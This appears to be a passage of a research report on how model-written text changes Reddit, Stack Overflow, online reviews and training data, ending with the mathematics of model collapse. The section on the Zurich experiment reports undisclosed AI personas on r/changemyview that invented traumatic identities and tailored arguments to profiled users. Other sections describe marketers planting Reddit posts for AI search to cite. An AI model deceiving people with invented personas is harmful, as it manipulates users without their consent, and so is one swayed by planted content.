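The 3.4% limit also depends on how one measures chance variation. If one uses the spread of the placebo results as the margin of error, the limit rises to about 7%. The researchers warn against using the spread this way because neighbouring placebo periods share ten of their twelve months. Even the looser limit would narrowly exclude the 8% estimate.

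Many people had not yet tried a chatbot six months after the release, so a second comparison looks at 2024 and 2025. Posts to advice boards were then 24% higher, relative to hobby boards, than in 2021 and 2022. Much of the rise may be unrelated to demand for human advice, since Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and search engines may have sent more visitors there. Drift probably explains part of it too, because the only placebo run that fits a window this long shows a rise of about 10%. Even so, a large shift from advice boards to chatbots seems unlikely given these numbers.

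A decline in human posting could be hidden if model output had replaced the missing posts. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by running Fast-DetectGPT on 274,411 posts. They compared how each group's average score changed after ChatGPT's release, as they had with the post counts, and did not flag individual posts. If the detector wrongly gives high scores to a certain kind of writer, it does so in both periods, so the error cancels out.

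The average score for advice boards rose by 0.053 points relative to hobby boards. To convert this into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write posts for real Reddit titles. These posts scored 1.56 to 2.48 points higher than human ones. Dividing 0.053 by these gaps implies that the model-written share of posts rose 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more on advice boards than on hobby boards. That difference would have to be about 5.1 points to hide an 8% fall in human posting. For the model that was hardest to detect, the confidence interval extends to 6.5 points, so the test makes a hidden 8% fall unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

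Comments showed no extra rise, but that evidence is weaker because neither Fast-DetectGPT nor a second detector, Binoculars, could reliably distinguish two of the four models' replies from human ones.

Both tests compare advice boards with hobby boards, so they would show no change if model output had risen equally on both or if people had left both at the same rate. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Pangram's much higher figure for Reddit's opening posts. It supports the claim that people did not abandon advice boards in particular, where a chatbot should do the most damage.

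Subject matter partly explains why Stack Overflow emptied while Reddit's advice boards did not, since a programmer can test a chatbot's suggestion by running it and someone with a question about a divorce cannot. But Burtch and colleagues found no early fall in Reddit's developer communities, which cover much the same ground as Stack Overflow, so the rest of the difference comes from the sites themselves. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter posting rules push people with borderline questions towards a chatbot. Reddit's readers may also want to hear from someone who has been in their position, which a model cannot offer.

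### Who has stopped contributing

Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave Stack Overflow. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. In the communities where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active a year after joining fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while the committed regulars barely changed. Many people who now answer questions began by asking simple ones, so losing newcomers may mean having fewer experts some years later.

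Experts may already be leaving Stack Overflow. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 of its contributors over 17 months. According to the university's announcement, published on The Daily Blog as *AI drives experts from online community*, less established contributors tended to leave first, but high-reputation users left at an increasing rate that steadily closed the gap. Ching attributes this to "signal compression". He argues that when anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with a chatbot, a good answer no longer shows that its writer is an expert, so experts have less reason to write one.

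TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reports that the best contributors are "leaving in droves". That goes beyond the announcement, which gives no departure rates and describes less established users leaving ahead of the experts. Signal compression is also only one possible reason for experts to leave. Those who enjoy answering questions have far fewer to answer than in 2022, and might leave out of boredom even if nobody posted chatbot replies. Records of who stopped posting can't show which reason applies.

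The studies also disagree on who is leaving. In the published version of their study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. The Chinese team found that regular users stayed, but it studied seven communities where the pressure may have been lower than on Stack Overflow. Of these findings, the loss of newcomers is the best supported and the departure of experts the least.

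### From public questions to private chats

Programmers who ask a chatbot instead of a public forum often get a better and faster answer, but the exchange is private. If a new version of a widely used library had dropped an option and broken thousands of programs in 2014, one of the first people affected would have asked about it on Stack Overflow. Someone would have posted a fix, and someone else would have pointed out that it failed on Windows. The whole discussion, with its votes and dates, would then have been available to anyone who searched for the error message and to companies collecting training data.

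In 2026 each of those programmers asks a chatbot. The model has never seen the new version, so it may guess wrongly several times before something works. The fix is then stored in one person's chat history and on the servers of the company that runs the model. The next user's chatbot may start from the same wrong guess, and outsiders cannot tell how many people had the problem or what solved it.

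The loss is greatest for new software. The millions of answers that Stack Overflow collected before 2022 remain useful for software that has not changed, but the archive can help with anything newer only if people keep adding to it. Han and colleagues found that some new subjects did grow in importance, with the tag for OpenAI's API rising from 0.008% to 0.15% of the total in their data. At September 2026 volumes, 0.15% is a handful of questions a month at most.

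Models can also learn about new software from its documentation and source code, but Cornelißen considers it an open question whether that is enough. Documentation describes how the software should behave, while forum questions record where it confuses people or breaks.

Companies that run chatbots also have the chats themselves as a possible source of training data. TechRadar suggests that future models may learn from users who now ask chatbots the questions they once posted on Stack Overflow. When a coding agent tries a fix and runs the program, the log records whether the error went away, which is better evidence than an upvote from someone who may never have tried the code. But a chat usually contains no second opinion, and a user who gives up rarely explains why.

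The larger difference is who can see the data. Anyone could download Stack Overflow's questions and answers, so companies and university researchers could work from the same posts. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see its logs. A research group that relies on public web pages, such as the Allen Institute for AI, has no comparable data, and neither does a new company without users.

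## Do votes and moderators still pick out good human answers?

Votes and moderation never tested whether a person wrote an answer. Before ChatGPT this hardly mattered, because people wrote nearly every answer and readers only had to judge its quality. Readers now vote on human and model answers without knowing which is which, and anyone can buy extra votes for a few cents each. Moderators remove model output where a forum forbids it, but they also delete some human answers by mistake.

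### How readers respond to model output

In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used EditLens to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published from June 2025 to February 2026. EditLens estimates how heavily a model has written or edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Heavy chatbot users may differ from other authors in many ways, so the researchers compared each post with others by the same person, which left 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors.

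A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments). If this small effect holds along the whole scale, raising a post's score from 0.4 to 0.9 would add about 8%, or five or six reactions and comments on a typical post.

Most of the effect comes from the length of the posts and whether they contain links. For each 0.1 increase on the scale, posts were 3% longer and 12% less likely to contain a link. In the researchers' model, 1% more words goes with about 0.31% more engagement, so the extra length explains roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points. Posts without links also did better, which explains another third of the effect. With these and eight other features held constant, the score had no detectable effect on total engagement and only a slight one on comments. LinkedIn readers apparently respond to long posts without links, and chatbots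 make long posts easy to write.

The study is correlational, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. People may turn to a chatbot for the posts they care about most. The detector is also imperfect, since it put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in its highest class. If it tends to score longer human posts higher, some of the association with length comes from the detector.

The LinkedIn study is weak evidence about Reddit's votes, because LinkedIn has no downvote and a comment counts as engagement even when it is a complaint. La Cava and colleagues' comparison of Reddit comments is more direct evidence, and it mostly found no consistent difference in score between flagged and unflagged ones. The LinkedIn study is more useful for explaining why voters don't penalise model output. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged messages more harshly once they believed that AI had helped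 write them, and a study of TikTok in which labels on AI-generated posts reduced engagement. Reddit's voters might react the same way if they knew that AI had helped write a comment, but posters rarely tell them.

### Bought votes and planted posts

Some votes don't come from readers. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists the prices sellers advertised on 2 November 2026. One site, UpvoteMax, offered upvotes at 2 cents and downvotes at 1 cent. It said the votes came from accounts at least six months old and arrived at 50 an hour, so that the rise would look natural. Another site sold Reddit accounts registered in 2022 for 56 cents. Nobody outside Reddit knows how many of the purchased votes get past its checks.

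At these prices, the thresholds that dataset builders have used cost only a few cents to reach. OpenAI's WebText required a Reddit post with at least 3 karma. A post starts at 1, so two bought votes would be enough, for 4 cents. The ELI5 answers needed a score of two, which costs 2 cents. Both datasets predate chatbots, but a developer who applied the same rules to new posts would be relying on votes that a spammer can buy in bulk. A threshold of 100 would cost about $2 per post.

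Vote-selling is older than ChatGPT. In 2017 a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up Reddit. The reason for doing it has changed, because a marketer who plants a post can now reach people who never visit Reddit, through AI answers that cite it. EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* cites a count by Semrush, a marketing software firm, in which 11.3% of answers from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode cited Reddit, more than any other site. Marketers call trying to appear in such answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

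*Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes how the GEO agency ReachLLM works. Its founder, Shanzila Ahmed, said that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's Reddit posts within a day of their creation. Reddit later took some of them down, and her response was to keep posting so that there would always be something to cite. She also said that some clients in niche industries had done well by founding and moderating their own subreddits. Moderating a subreddit lets a company decide which comments about its product stay up.

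Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that r/Biohackers, an established board about self-experimentation, confined discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to a weekly thread in June 2026. Its moderators said vendors had been planting posts for AI tools to pick up.

Reddit said on 6 July 2026 that its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and preventing more than 23 million views of spam, according to Social Media Today, a trade news site. Over the previous three months it had also removed almost 2 million inauthentic votes a day on posts. Reddit says it now uses language models to find coordinated fakes that its older systems missed, and that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. It says it is catching more spam because its tools have improved, and that spam itself has not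 grown much.

The number of fake votes caught is weak evidence of how many remain. Reddit would remove about 2 million votes a day whether it caught nine in ten of 2.2 million fakes or one in ten of 20 million. The company published neither an estimate of what it misses nor the total number of votes. According to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had given the spam figure three weeks earlier as "up to" 23 million views a day, which makes it a peak rather than an average.

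The removals help a developer who copies a thread weeks after people posted in it, because Reddit has had time to remove the fake votes it can find. A chatbot that searches Reddit live may read the score before Reddit removes them.

### The Zurich experiment

On the debate board r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the reply a "delta". A delta is a stronger signal than an upvote because it comes from the person the reply was written for, who must have read it.

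Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI personas on the board for about four months without telling anyone, and the experiment became public in 2025. They posted 1,783 model-written comments, about 15 a day on a board that gets some 7,000 comments daily. For some comments, a second language model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics so that the reply could appeal to them. Several personas claimed made-up experiences. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and another a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

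The 1,783 comments won 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, which is more than twice the rate of about 3% that Novaknown gives for human commenters. Novaknown also gives success rates of 18% for tailored replies and 17% for untailored ones. These are too high to be shares of all the comments, so the researchers presumably left many out of the calculation. The human average probably includes a lot of passing remarks, so the gap between a model and a committed human debater is likely to be smaller.

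The researchers said that 21 of their original 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning other users could no longer see their posts, so Novaknown's claim that nobody caught the accounts is only partly true. The other 13 carried on until the researchers came forward. The people they argued with reportedly never noticed. These 13 accounts would also have passed Reddit's check for a person behind an account, since a researcher was running each of them.

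The board bans undisclosed model output, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. The researchers argued that it could not have worked if people had known about it. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and Reddit made legal demands of the researchers. The team then dropped its plans to publish, so no journal has reviewed the preliminary results.

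Regardless of the argument over consent, someone who collected persuasive human arguments from r/changemyview that winter, using deltas as the mark of quality, would have picked up invented testimony about sexual abuse that the original poster had endorsed. There would not have been much of it, because the experiment was tiny relative to the board. But a marketer or a political campaign would have no reason to stop after four months or to admit what it had done.

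### What moderators can and cannot remove

Reddit has no site-wide rule against model-written posts. When Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new measures against bots on 25 March 2026, he declined to set one and called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Reddit removes about 100,000 harmful automated accounts a day and labels the permitted ones, but a person may paste in a chatbot's reply unless the subreddit forbids it.

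Many subreddits have no rules on AI use for moderators to enforce. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, reports that 20% of 800 of the most popular subreddits had such rules in 2023. *AI Rules?* (2024) covered more than 300,000 subreddits and found the rules uncommon overall, although the number of subreddits with them had more than doubled within a year. Both counts are old, and the share is probably higher today.

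Volunteers largely enforce these rules. Community moderators made more than 52% of all post and comment removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to The Star. Their job has also become harder because Reddit has let users hide their posting history since 2025, and moderators complain that bot farms use this to conceal patterns that would expose them.

The history board r/AskHistorians is among the most strictly moderated. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and one of its moderators, explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) that votes were a problem for the board long before chatbots. Reddit shows a comment to more people as it gains votes, which adds to the head start of early answers, so a quick joke can end up above the long answer that a historian is still writing. The moderators therefore delete everything that is not an in-depth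 answer, and most model output too. This means a top answer on this board has passed a human check as well as a vote.

Screening for AI also harms real contributors, according to Gilbert, who is on the board's moderation team. Users increasingly accuse one another of using AI, and the accused are often real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part in the board for years. The accusations fall disproportionately on people who learned English as a second language and people with disabilities. The moderators delete public accusations, but they have also banned real people they mistook for bots, and some of those people have left despite the board's appeals process. Gilbert gives no numbers, so we can't calculate a false positive rate. But her account is more credible on this point because she is reporting her own team's mistakes.

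*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an optional tool for moderators that uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rules. Moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations for them or removes the posts outright. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later in the year. In communities that choose automatic removal, a comment still being up no longer implies that a person looked at it.

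### What bans did on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange provides a cleaner test of moderation, because some of its communities banned model-written answers soon after ChatGPT's release and most did not. Moderators enforced the bans with detectors and their own judgement, and suspended some offenders. Ma and colleagues found that the bans sharply cut the share of answers that a detector flagged, though not to zero.

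To find out what harm the bans did, they matched 15 of the 18 communities that had a ban with 85 that didn't but were similar in traits such as age, number of questions and views per post. They then compared weekly changes in the two groups using difference-in-differences, the method Ibrahim and Zaki applied to Reddit.

With the bans in place, the number of questions rose by about 13% relative to the comparison group, and answers per question held steady. But the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 17%, a drop of roughly a fifth. Both changes came from communities outside science and technology, where questions rose by about a quarter and the share with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 6.7 points from about 20%. Neither measure changed detectably in the science and technology communities.

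Quick acceptances may have fallen partly because askers had been accepting chatbots' answers, which would be further evidence that readers' approval does not depend on human authorship. But unless the detector missed a great deal of model output, people must also have changed how they wrote. The communities received about one answer per question, and the detector flagged 3.6% of answers, or about four per hundred questions. Deleting those could account for the loss of 3.3 quick acceptances per hundred questions only if askers had quickly accepted nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues did find that questions and answers became longer and more personal after the bans, and such answers take more time.

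There are reasons to be careful with the 13%. The data begin on the day of ChatGPT's release and the first bans followed within weeks, so there is little data from before the bans in the communities that adopted them first. The result held when the researchers left those communities out. They also cite an earlier study by Wang and Zheng that found the opposite, a drop in both questions and answers after bans, in data mostly from Stack Overflow. All of this describes the models of early 2023, which were unreliable on technical subjects. A programming community that bans AI answers might now lose its quick answers too.

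### What a vote count tells a dataset builder

A filter reduces contamination only if model output passes it less often than human writing does. Let *p* be the share of model output before filtering, *m* the share of model-written answers that pass and *h* the share of human answers that pass. Then:

share of model output after filtering = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Suppose that 10% of a forum's answers are model output and a developer keeps only those with at least ten votes. If voters treat both kinds alike, the filtered set is still 10% model output, however high the threshold. If 12% of the model answers reach ten votes but only 10% of the human ones do, the share rises to nearly 12%. Suppose instead that moderators delete 80% of the model output and wrongly delete 2% of the human answers. The share then falls to 2.2%. These deletion rates are invented, since no forum publishes real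 ones, but moderation can lower the share of model output, which votes mostly can't do on current evidence.

If Gilbert is right about whom people accuse, deleting even 2% of human answers disproportionately removes answers by people writing in a second language. A developer who collects the rest then gets a slightly narrower sample of human writing than the forum received.

Votes still indicate quality, at least where voters can test an answer. When several programmers run a piece of code and upvote it, the code probably works, whoever wrote it. A developer who only wants correct answers can keep using such votes, but one who needs human-written text has to rely on the posting date and, for recent posts, on whether the forum banned model output and had moderators enforcing the ban.

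Votes are least reliable on posts about products, where someone has a reason to pay for them, and in close comparisons. If a preference dataset labels the higher-scoring of two comments as better, a single vote can decide the label. Requiring a wide gap between the scores would raise the number of votes needed to fake a label, but it would also discard most comments on small boards, where few posts get more than a handful of votes.

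## Can online reviews still be read as customers' own words?

Readers can test a programming answer by running the code, but they can't check whether a restaurant's soup was cold on the night a reviewer ate there. They rely on the review to describe a real customer's visit, so a review of a visit that never happened is worthless, however plausible it sounds.

Sellers also gain more directly from false reviews than from planted forum posts. A Reddit post helps a marketer only if people read it or chatbots draw on it, while a false review immediately changes the average rating shoppers see.

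Researchers value reviews because each one has a star rating, so nobody has to label the text by hand. They can teach a program to recognise sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) by having it predict the stars from the words. Builders of recommender systems, the programs that suggest products and hotels, use the text to learn the reasons behind a rating. Two guests may both give a hotel four stars, one for the quiet rooms and the other for the bar.

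### What the platforms count

Yelp received about 22 million reviews in 2025. Its automated systems filtered out nearly 500,000 of them, or 2.3%, as suspected model output, according to Yelp's trust and safety report for that year. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 AI-generated reviews in 2024, about 0.7% of the 31.1 million it received (Tripadvisor, 2025).

These figures are the shares of reviews flagged as model-written, which may differ from the true shares, and Yelp's announcement gives no error rates. If its systems wrongly flagged 2.3% of human reviews, they might have caught no model output. If they never flagged a human review but caught only a fifth of the model-written ones, the true share would be about 11%. Reviews are also short, averaging 33 words on Trustpilot, and detectors often fail at that length. But Yelp has an advantage over outside researchers because it can see how an account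 behaves as well as what it posts.

Google and Trustpilot report totals for fake or rule-breaking reviews, but not how many of those reviews a model wrote. Google blocked or removed over 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion, according to Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. That was about 7% of the 61 million reviews posted that year, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Removals rose to 7.8 million in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility*.

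For the sites that count model output, it is a small part of what they remove. Tripadvisor linked 360,000 of its removals to businesses that rewarded their own staff for positive reviews, far more than it removed as AI-generated. Yelp hid or removed about 28% of its 2025 reviews, around twelve times as many as it suspected were model output.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) describes the existing evidence on the prevalence of AI-generated reviews as inconsistent, partly because many studies use reviews that the researchers generated themselves. There is therefore no reliable figure for Amazon, which supplies much of the product-review data.

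### Do model-written reviews lean towards five stars?

Sellers want praise, so one would expect model-written reviews to be unusually positive, and early evidence supported this. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) used GPT-3 to write fake restaurant reviews modelled on reviews by Yelp's vetted "elite" users. It found that AI-generated fakes had higher average ratings than authentic reviews and usually came from less established accounts. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and any such comparison depends on identifying the fakes correctly.

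Lerman and colleagues studied fake reviews without using detectors. They reasoned that when OpenAI releases a better model or cuts its prices, faking reviews gets easier while honest customers' experiences stay the same. They identified ten such dates in 2023 and 2024 and took 2.8 million Trustpilot reviews from the seven days before and after each one. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience, and fakes should be rarer among those. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences to compare the change in unverified reviews with the change in verified ones.

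Unverified reviews became slightly more negative. Relative to verified reviews, their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, the share with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the change. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using models to attack competitors, but acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may instead remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints.

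Another possible explanation, a more innocent one, is that better chatbots make it easier for dissatisfied customers to write complaints. New models often reach ordinary users as well as businesses. The lack of response to price cuts doesn't help decide between these explanations, because price hardly matters to either group. At GPT-4o's launch price of 1.5 cents per thousand output tokens, the text of a 33-word review cost less than a tenth of a cent. The researchers also found no significant change in how similar a company's reviews were to one another, whereas mass-produced fakes might be expected to resemble each other.

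The evidence doesn't support a general lean towards five stars. Whether ratings lean high or low probably depends on who is posting and which fakes a site's filters miss.

### Polished and invented reviews

Many people who use a chatbot to write a review are real customers. Becky Foley of Tripadvisor told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are not fake, and that ordinary travellers use AI to polish their writing. The company removes such reviews anyway, because it doesn't want travellers to find "a sea of sameness". If Foley is right and the site's detection is accurate, more than 107,000 of the reviews it removed in 2024 described real trips. Yelp also forbids reviewers to use outside AI tools.

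A hotel guest might type "room ok, lift broken 2 days, staff nice about it" and ask a chatbot to make it read better. A marketer who has never seen the hotel might give a chatbot its description and ask for a believable three-star review. A detector analyzes only the wording, so it may well score both texts the same.

An invented review may even look more human if the marketer takes some care. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), researchers studied how people write product reviews and used what they learned to prompt OpenAI's o1 model. They told it to keep many reviews short, use slang and capital letters sparingly, and make more errors in two-star and three-star reviews. Neither people nor language models could tell the generated reviews from real ones.

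A booking record can distinguish a guest's review from a marketer's, because only the guest has one. It can't show whether the review is accurate or whether the guest wrote it herself. It also works badly for restaurants, where customers who paid in cash may have no record.

### What "verified purchase" verifies

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label confirms only the sale, and journalists have found several ways companies get around it, according to *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021). Companies give customers free products in exchange for praise. Some send parcels to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts, which creates a genuine order for a fake review. Others take over reviews written for a different product.

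A seller can secretly give a product away by reimbursing the buyer. The buyer orders at full price, posts a five-star review and then gets the money back through a separate payment. The site's records show an ordinary sale, so the review gets the "verified purchase" label.

Suppose the product is a $20 phone case that costs $5 to make and ship, and the site keeps 15% of the price. The seller receives $17, pays the buyer back $20 and loses the case, so the review costs $8, compared with 2 cents for an upvote on Reddit. The label therefore makes fake reviews much more expensive, and a chatbot doesn't reduce that expense because it only does the writing. Spending $8 may still be worthwhile for a seller whose new product has no reviews.

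Keeping only verified reviews also removes most of the complaints from a dataset. In Lerman and colleagues' data, about 40% of Trustpilot reviews were unverified. Before the model releases and price cuts, these averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same companies, and their share of one-star ratings was 26 percentage points higher. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, while unhappy ones may prefer to stay anonymous.

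### What the law forbids

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. Under the rule, a business may not write, buy, sell or publish a review if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or materially misrepresents the experience, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). Penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation.

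This test doesn't depend on who chose the words. A business breaks the rule if it posts a review that a chatbot invented for an imaginary customer, but a real customer can have a chatbot tidy an honest review without breaking it.

The rule only partly covers reimbursed orders. It prohibits rewards that depend on whether a review is positive or negative, so a seller may not offer a refund in exchange for a five-star review. Refunds offered for any review, whether positive or negative, are not banned in the same way, although the FTC's separate guidelines call for reviewers to disclose such payments. The FTC had also proposed a ban on reusing one product's reviews to sell a substantially different product, but dropped that part before finalising the rule.

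Enforcement started slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. Growth Cave had allegedly used testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. The agency alleged that they had offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had posted five-star reviews for repair businesses that did not exist.

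The fashion retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle allegations that it had misled shoppers about its reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. Shein did not admit liability. The reported allegations did not depend on whether a model had written the reviews.

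In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a review generator. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the ban. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC argued that the tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft of a review for a customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, which is hard to explain as customers drafting their own. But the FTC noted that its original complaint never alleged that anyone had published them. A business that posts invented reviews can still face a case, whatever tool it used.

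European law puts more responsibility on the sites. Since May 2022, EU rules have required traders to tell shoppers whether and how they check that reviews come from real customers, and have forbidden them to claim that reviews do unless they take reasonable steps to check. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews, and since April 2025 it has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The UK regulator can fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Both laws are mainly concerned with whether a customer had the experience, so AI editing alone does not make a review fake. In March 2026, according to Wikipedia, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot $4.6 million, partly for failing to verify that reviews were authentic.

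### What this does to datasets

False reviews may do less damage to a sentiment dataset than expected, because an invented five-star review usually contains praise, and a program trained on it still learns that praise goes with five stars. The label becomes unreliable only when the text and the stars disagree. This may happen more often with model output. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found more such mismatches in AI-generated reviews.

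Datasets for detecting fake reviews are more vulnerable, because researchers often treat "Verified Purchase" reviews as truthful examples. In *Confounds and Overestimations*, a program distinguished supposedly truthful Amazon reviews from paid participants' deceptive reviews about as well as from the participants' truthful ones. The program was probably relying mainly on differences between the sources, not on signs of deception. The researchers also suggest that some of the Amazon reviews may have been deceptive despite the label.

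Invented reviews should harm recommender systems most, since these systems try to learn what a particular person likes and an invented review doesn't reflect anyone's taste. Ziv and colleagues tested this with Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, long before chatbots. They had a language model produce two alternatives to the human reviews, one imitating customers who use AI to improve their own reviews and the other imitating a platform that generates reviews from ratings and hotel details. They then trained the same kind of recommender on each set.

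The recommender trained on human reviews was best at predicting ratings and ranking hotels, and it also performed well when tested on model-written reviews. The recommenders trained on model output did worse on both kinds of review, but they still beat a recommender that had no review text. Prompting the language model to write in an encouraging or critical tone narrowed the gap with human reviews.

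The experiment replaced human reviews with model output, a much more drastic change than the few per cent that Yelp and Tripadvisor report catching. Ziv and colleagues cite a study in which AI-paraphrased hotel reviews resembled one another more than they resembled the originals. Polishing may therefore remove details that distinguish one guest from another even when the opinion survives, and star ratings would not show the loss.

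Nobody appears to have measured how sentiment or recommendation results change when a dataset includes reviews actually posted since 2023. Ziv and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no earlier work on how AI-generated reviews affect recommender performance, and their own study is a simulation. Comparing a dataset from 2021 with one from 2025 would not isolate the effect of AI-generated reviews, because products, customers and the sites' filters also changed.

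## Why can training on model output make models worse?

Ziv and colleagues' hotel recommenders learned from model output only once. On the web, the process can repeat, as chatbots write posts, developers train new models on those posts, and the new models write more. Researchers call the damage that can build up over these rounds model collapse, though they disagree about what counts as damage. Some of the damage comes from chance, because each model learns from a limited sample of text, and some comes from the way chatbots choose words. How bad it gets depends mostly on whether developers keep the older human text.

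### How rare words disappear

A very simple language model could work just by counting words. It reads a million words, records how often each one occurs, and then writes a million words of its own, choosing each at random according to those frequencies. A word that occurred once in the original has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each position, so the chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. A second model that learns from the new text then gives the missing word a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back.

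*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how quickly words disappear when each model learns only from the previous model's output. If a word occurred *λ* times in the human text, the probability that it has vanished after *k* generations is about e^(−*λg*), where *g* is 1 for the first generation and each later generation replaces it with 1 − e^(−*g*). After ten generations, *g* is 0.17, so a word that occurred once has an 84% chance of having vanished and a word that occurred ten times has an 18% chance, while one that occurred a hundred times has almost certainly survived. Collecting more text therefore protects a word only if the extra text contains more uses of it.

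When each model in a long enough chain is trained on the previous one's output, only one option survives. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that each option's chance of surviving equals its original share. If 20% of a forum's answers recommend one library and 80% recommend another, a fifth of chains would end with models that recommend only the first library, and the rest with models that recommend only the second. The first library's average share across many chains stays at 20%, but every chain has lost one of the answers.

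Real language models learn patterns that many words share, so they rarely give an unseen phrase a probability of exactly zero. But they make mistakes that a word counter cannot. A model may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a product's ratings will produce many three-star ratings even if nearly all customers gave one or five stars. The training procedure may also favour some solutions over others, however much data there is. Shumailov and colleagues note that the next model learns these mistakes as if they were facts, then adds its own.

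### Chatbots favour likely words

Chatbots usually draw words at probabilities that differ from the ones they learned. Developers often set a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. The program raises each learned probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

In the earlier sentence about the bread, the probabilities were 70% for "oven", 20% for "toaster" and 10% for "freezer". A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 91%, 7% and 2%. If a second model learned those frequencies perfectly and used the same temperature, it would write "oven" 99.3% of the time and "freezer" about once in 2,400 times.

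Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low temperatures and similar settings remove rare cases from the text that the next model learns from. No amount of extra data would prevent this loss, because the second model has correctly learned what the first one wrote. This effect probably matters more than chance for a phrase that appears thousands of times, since chance almost never eliminates such a phrase within a few generations.

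### The normal distribution

The effect of chance on variety is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes adult heights fairly well. Its mean and its variance, a measure of spread, define the whole curve. We can draw *n* numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw *n* numbers from that one, and keep repeating these steps.

The simplest estimate of variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This comes out slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The shortfall is a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per generation, so after *t* generations:

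expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 numbers per generation, 100 generations leave 37% of the variance. With a million numbers, they leave 99.99%.

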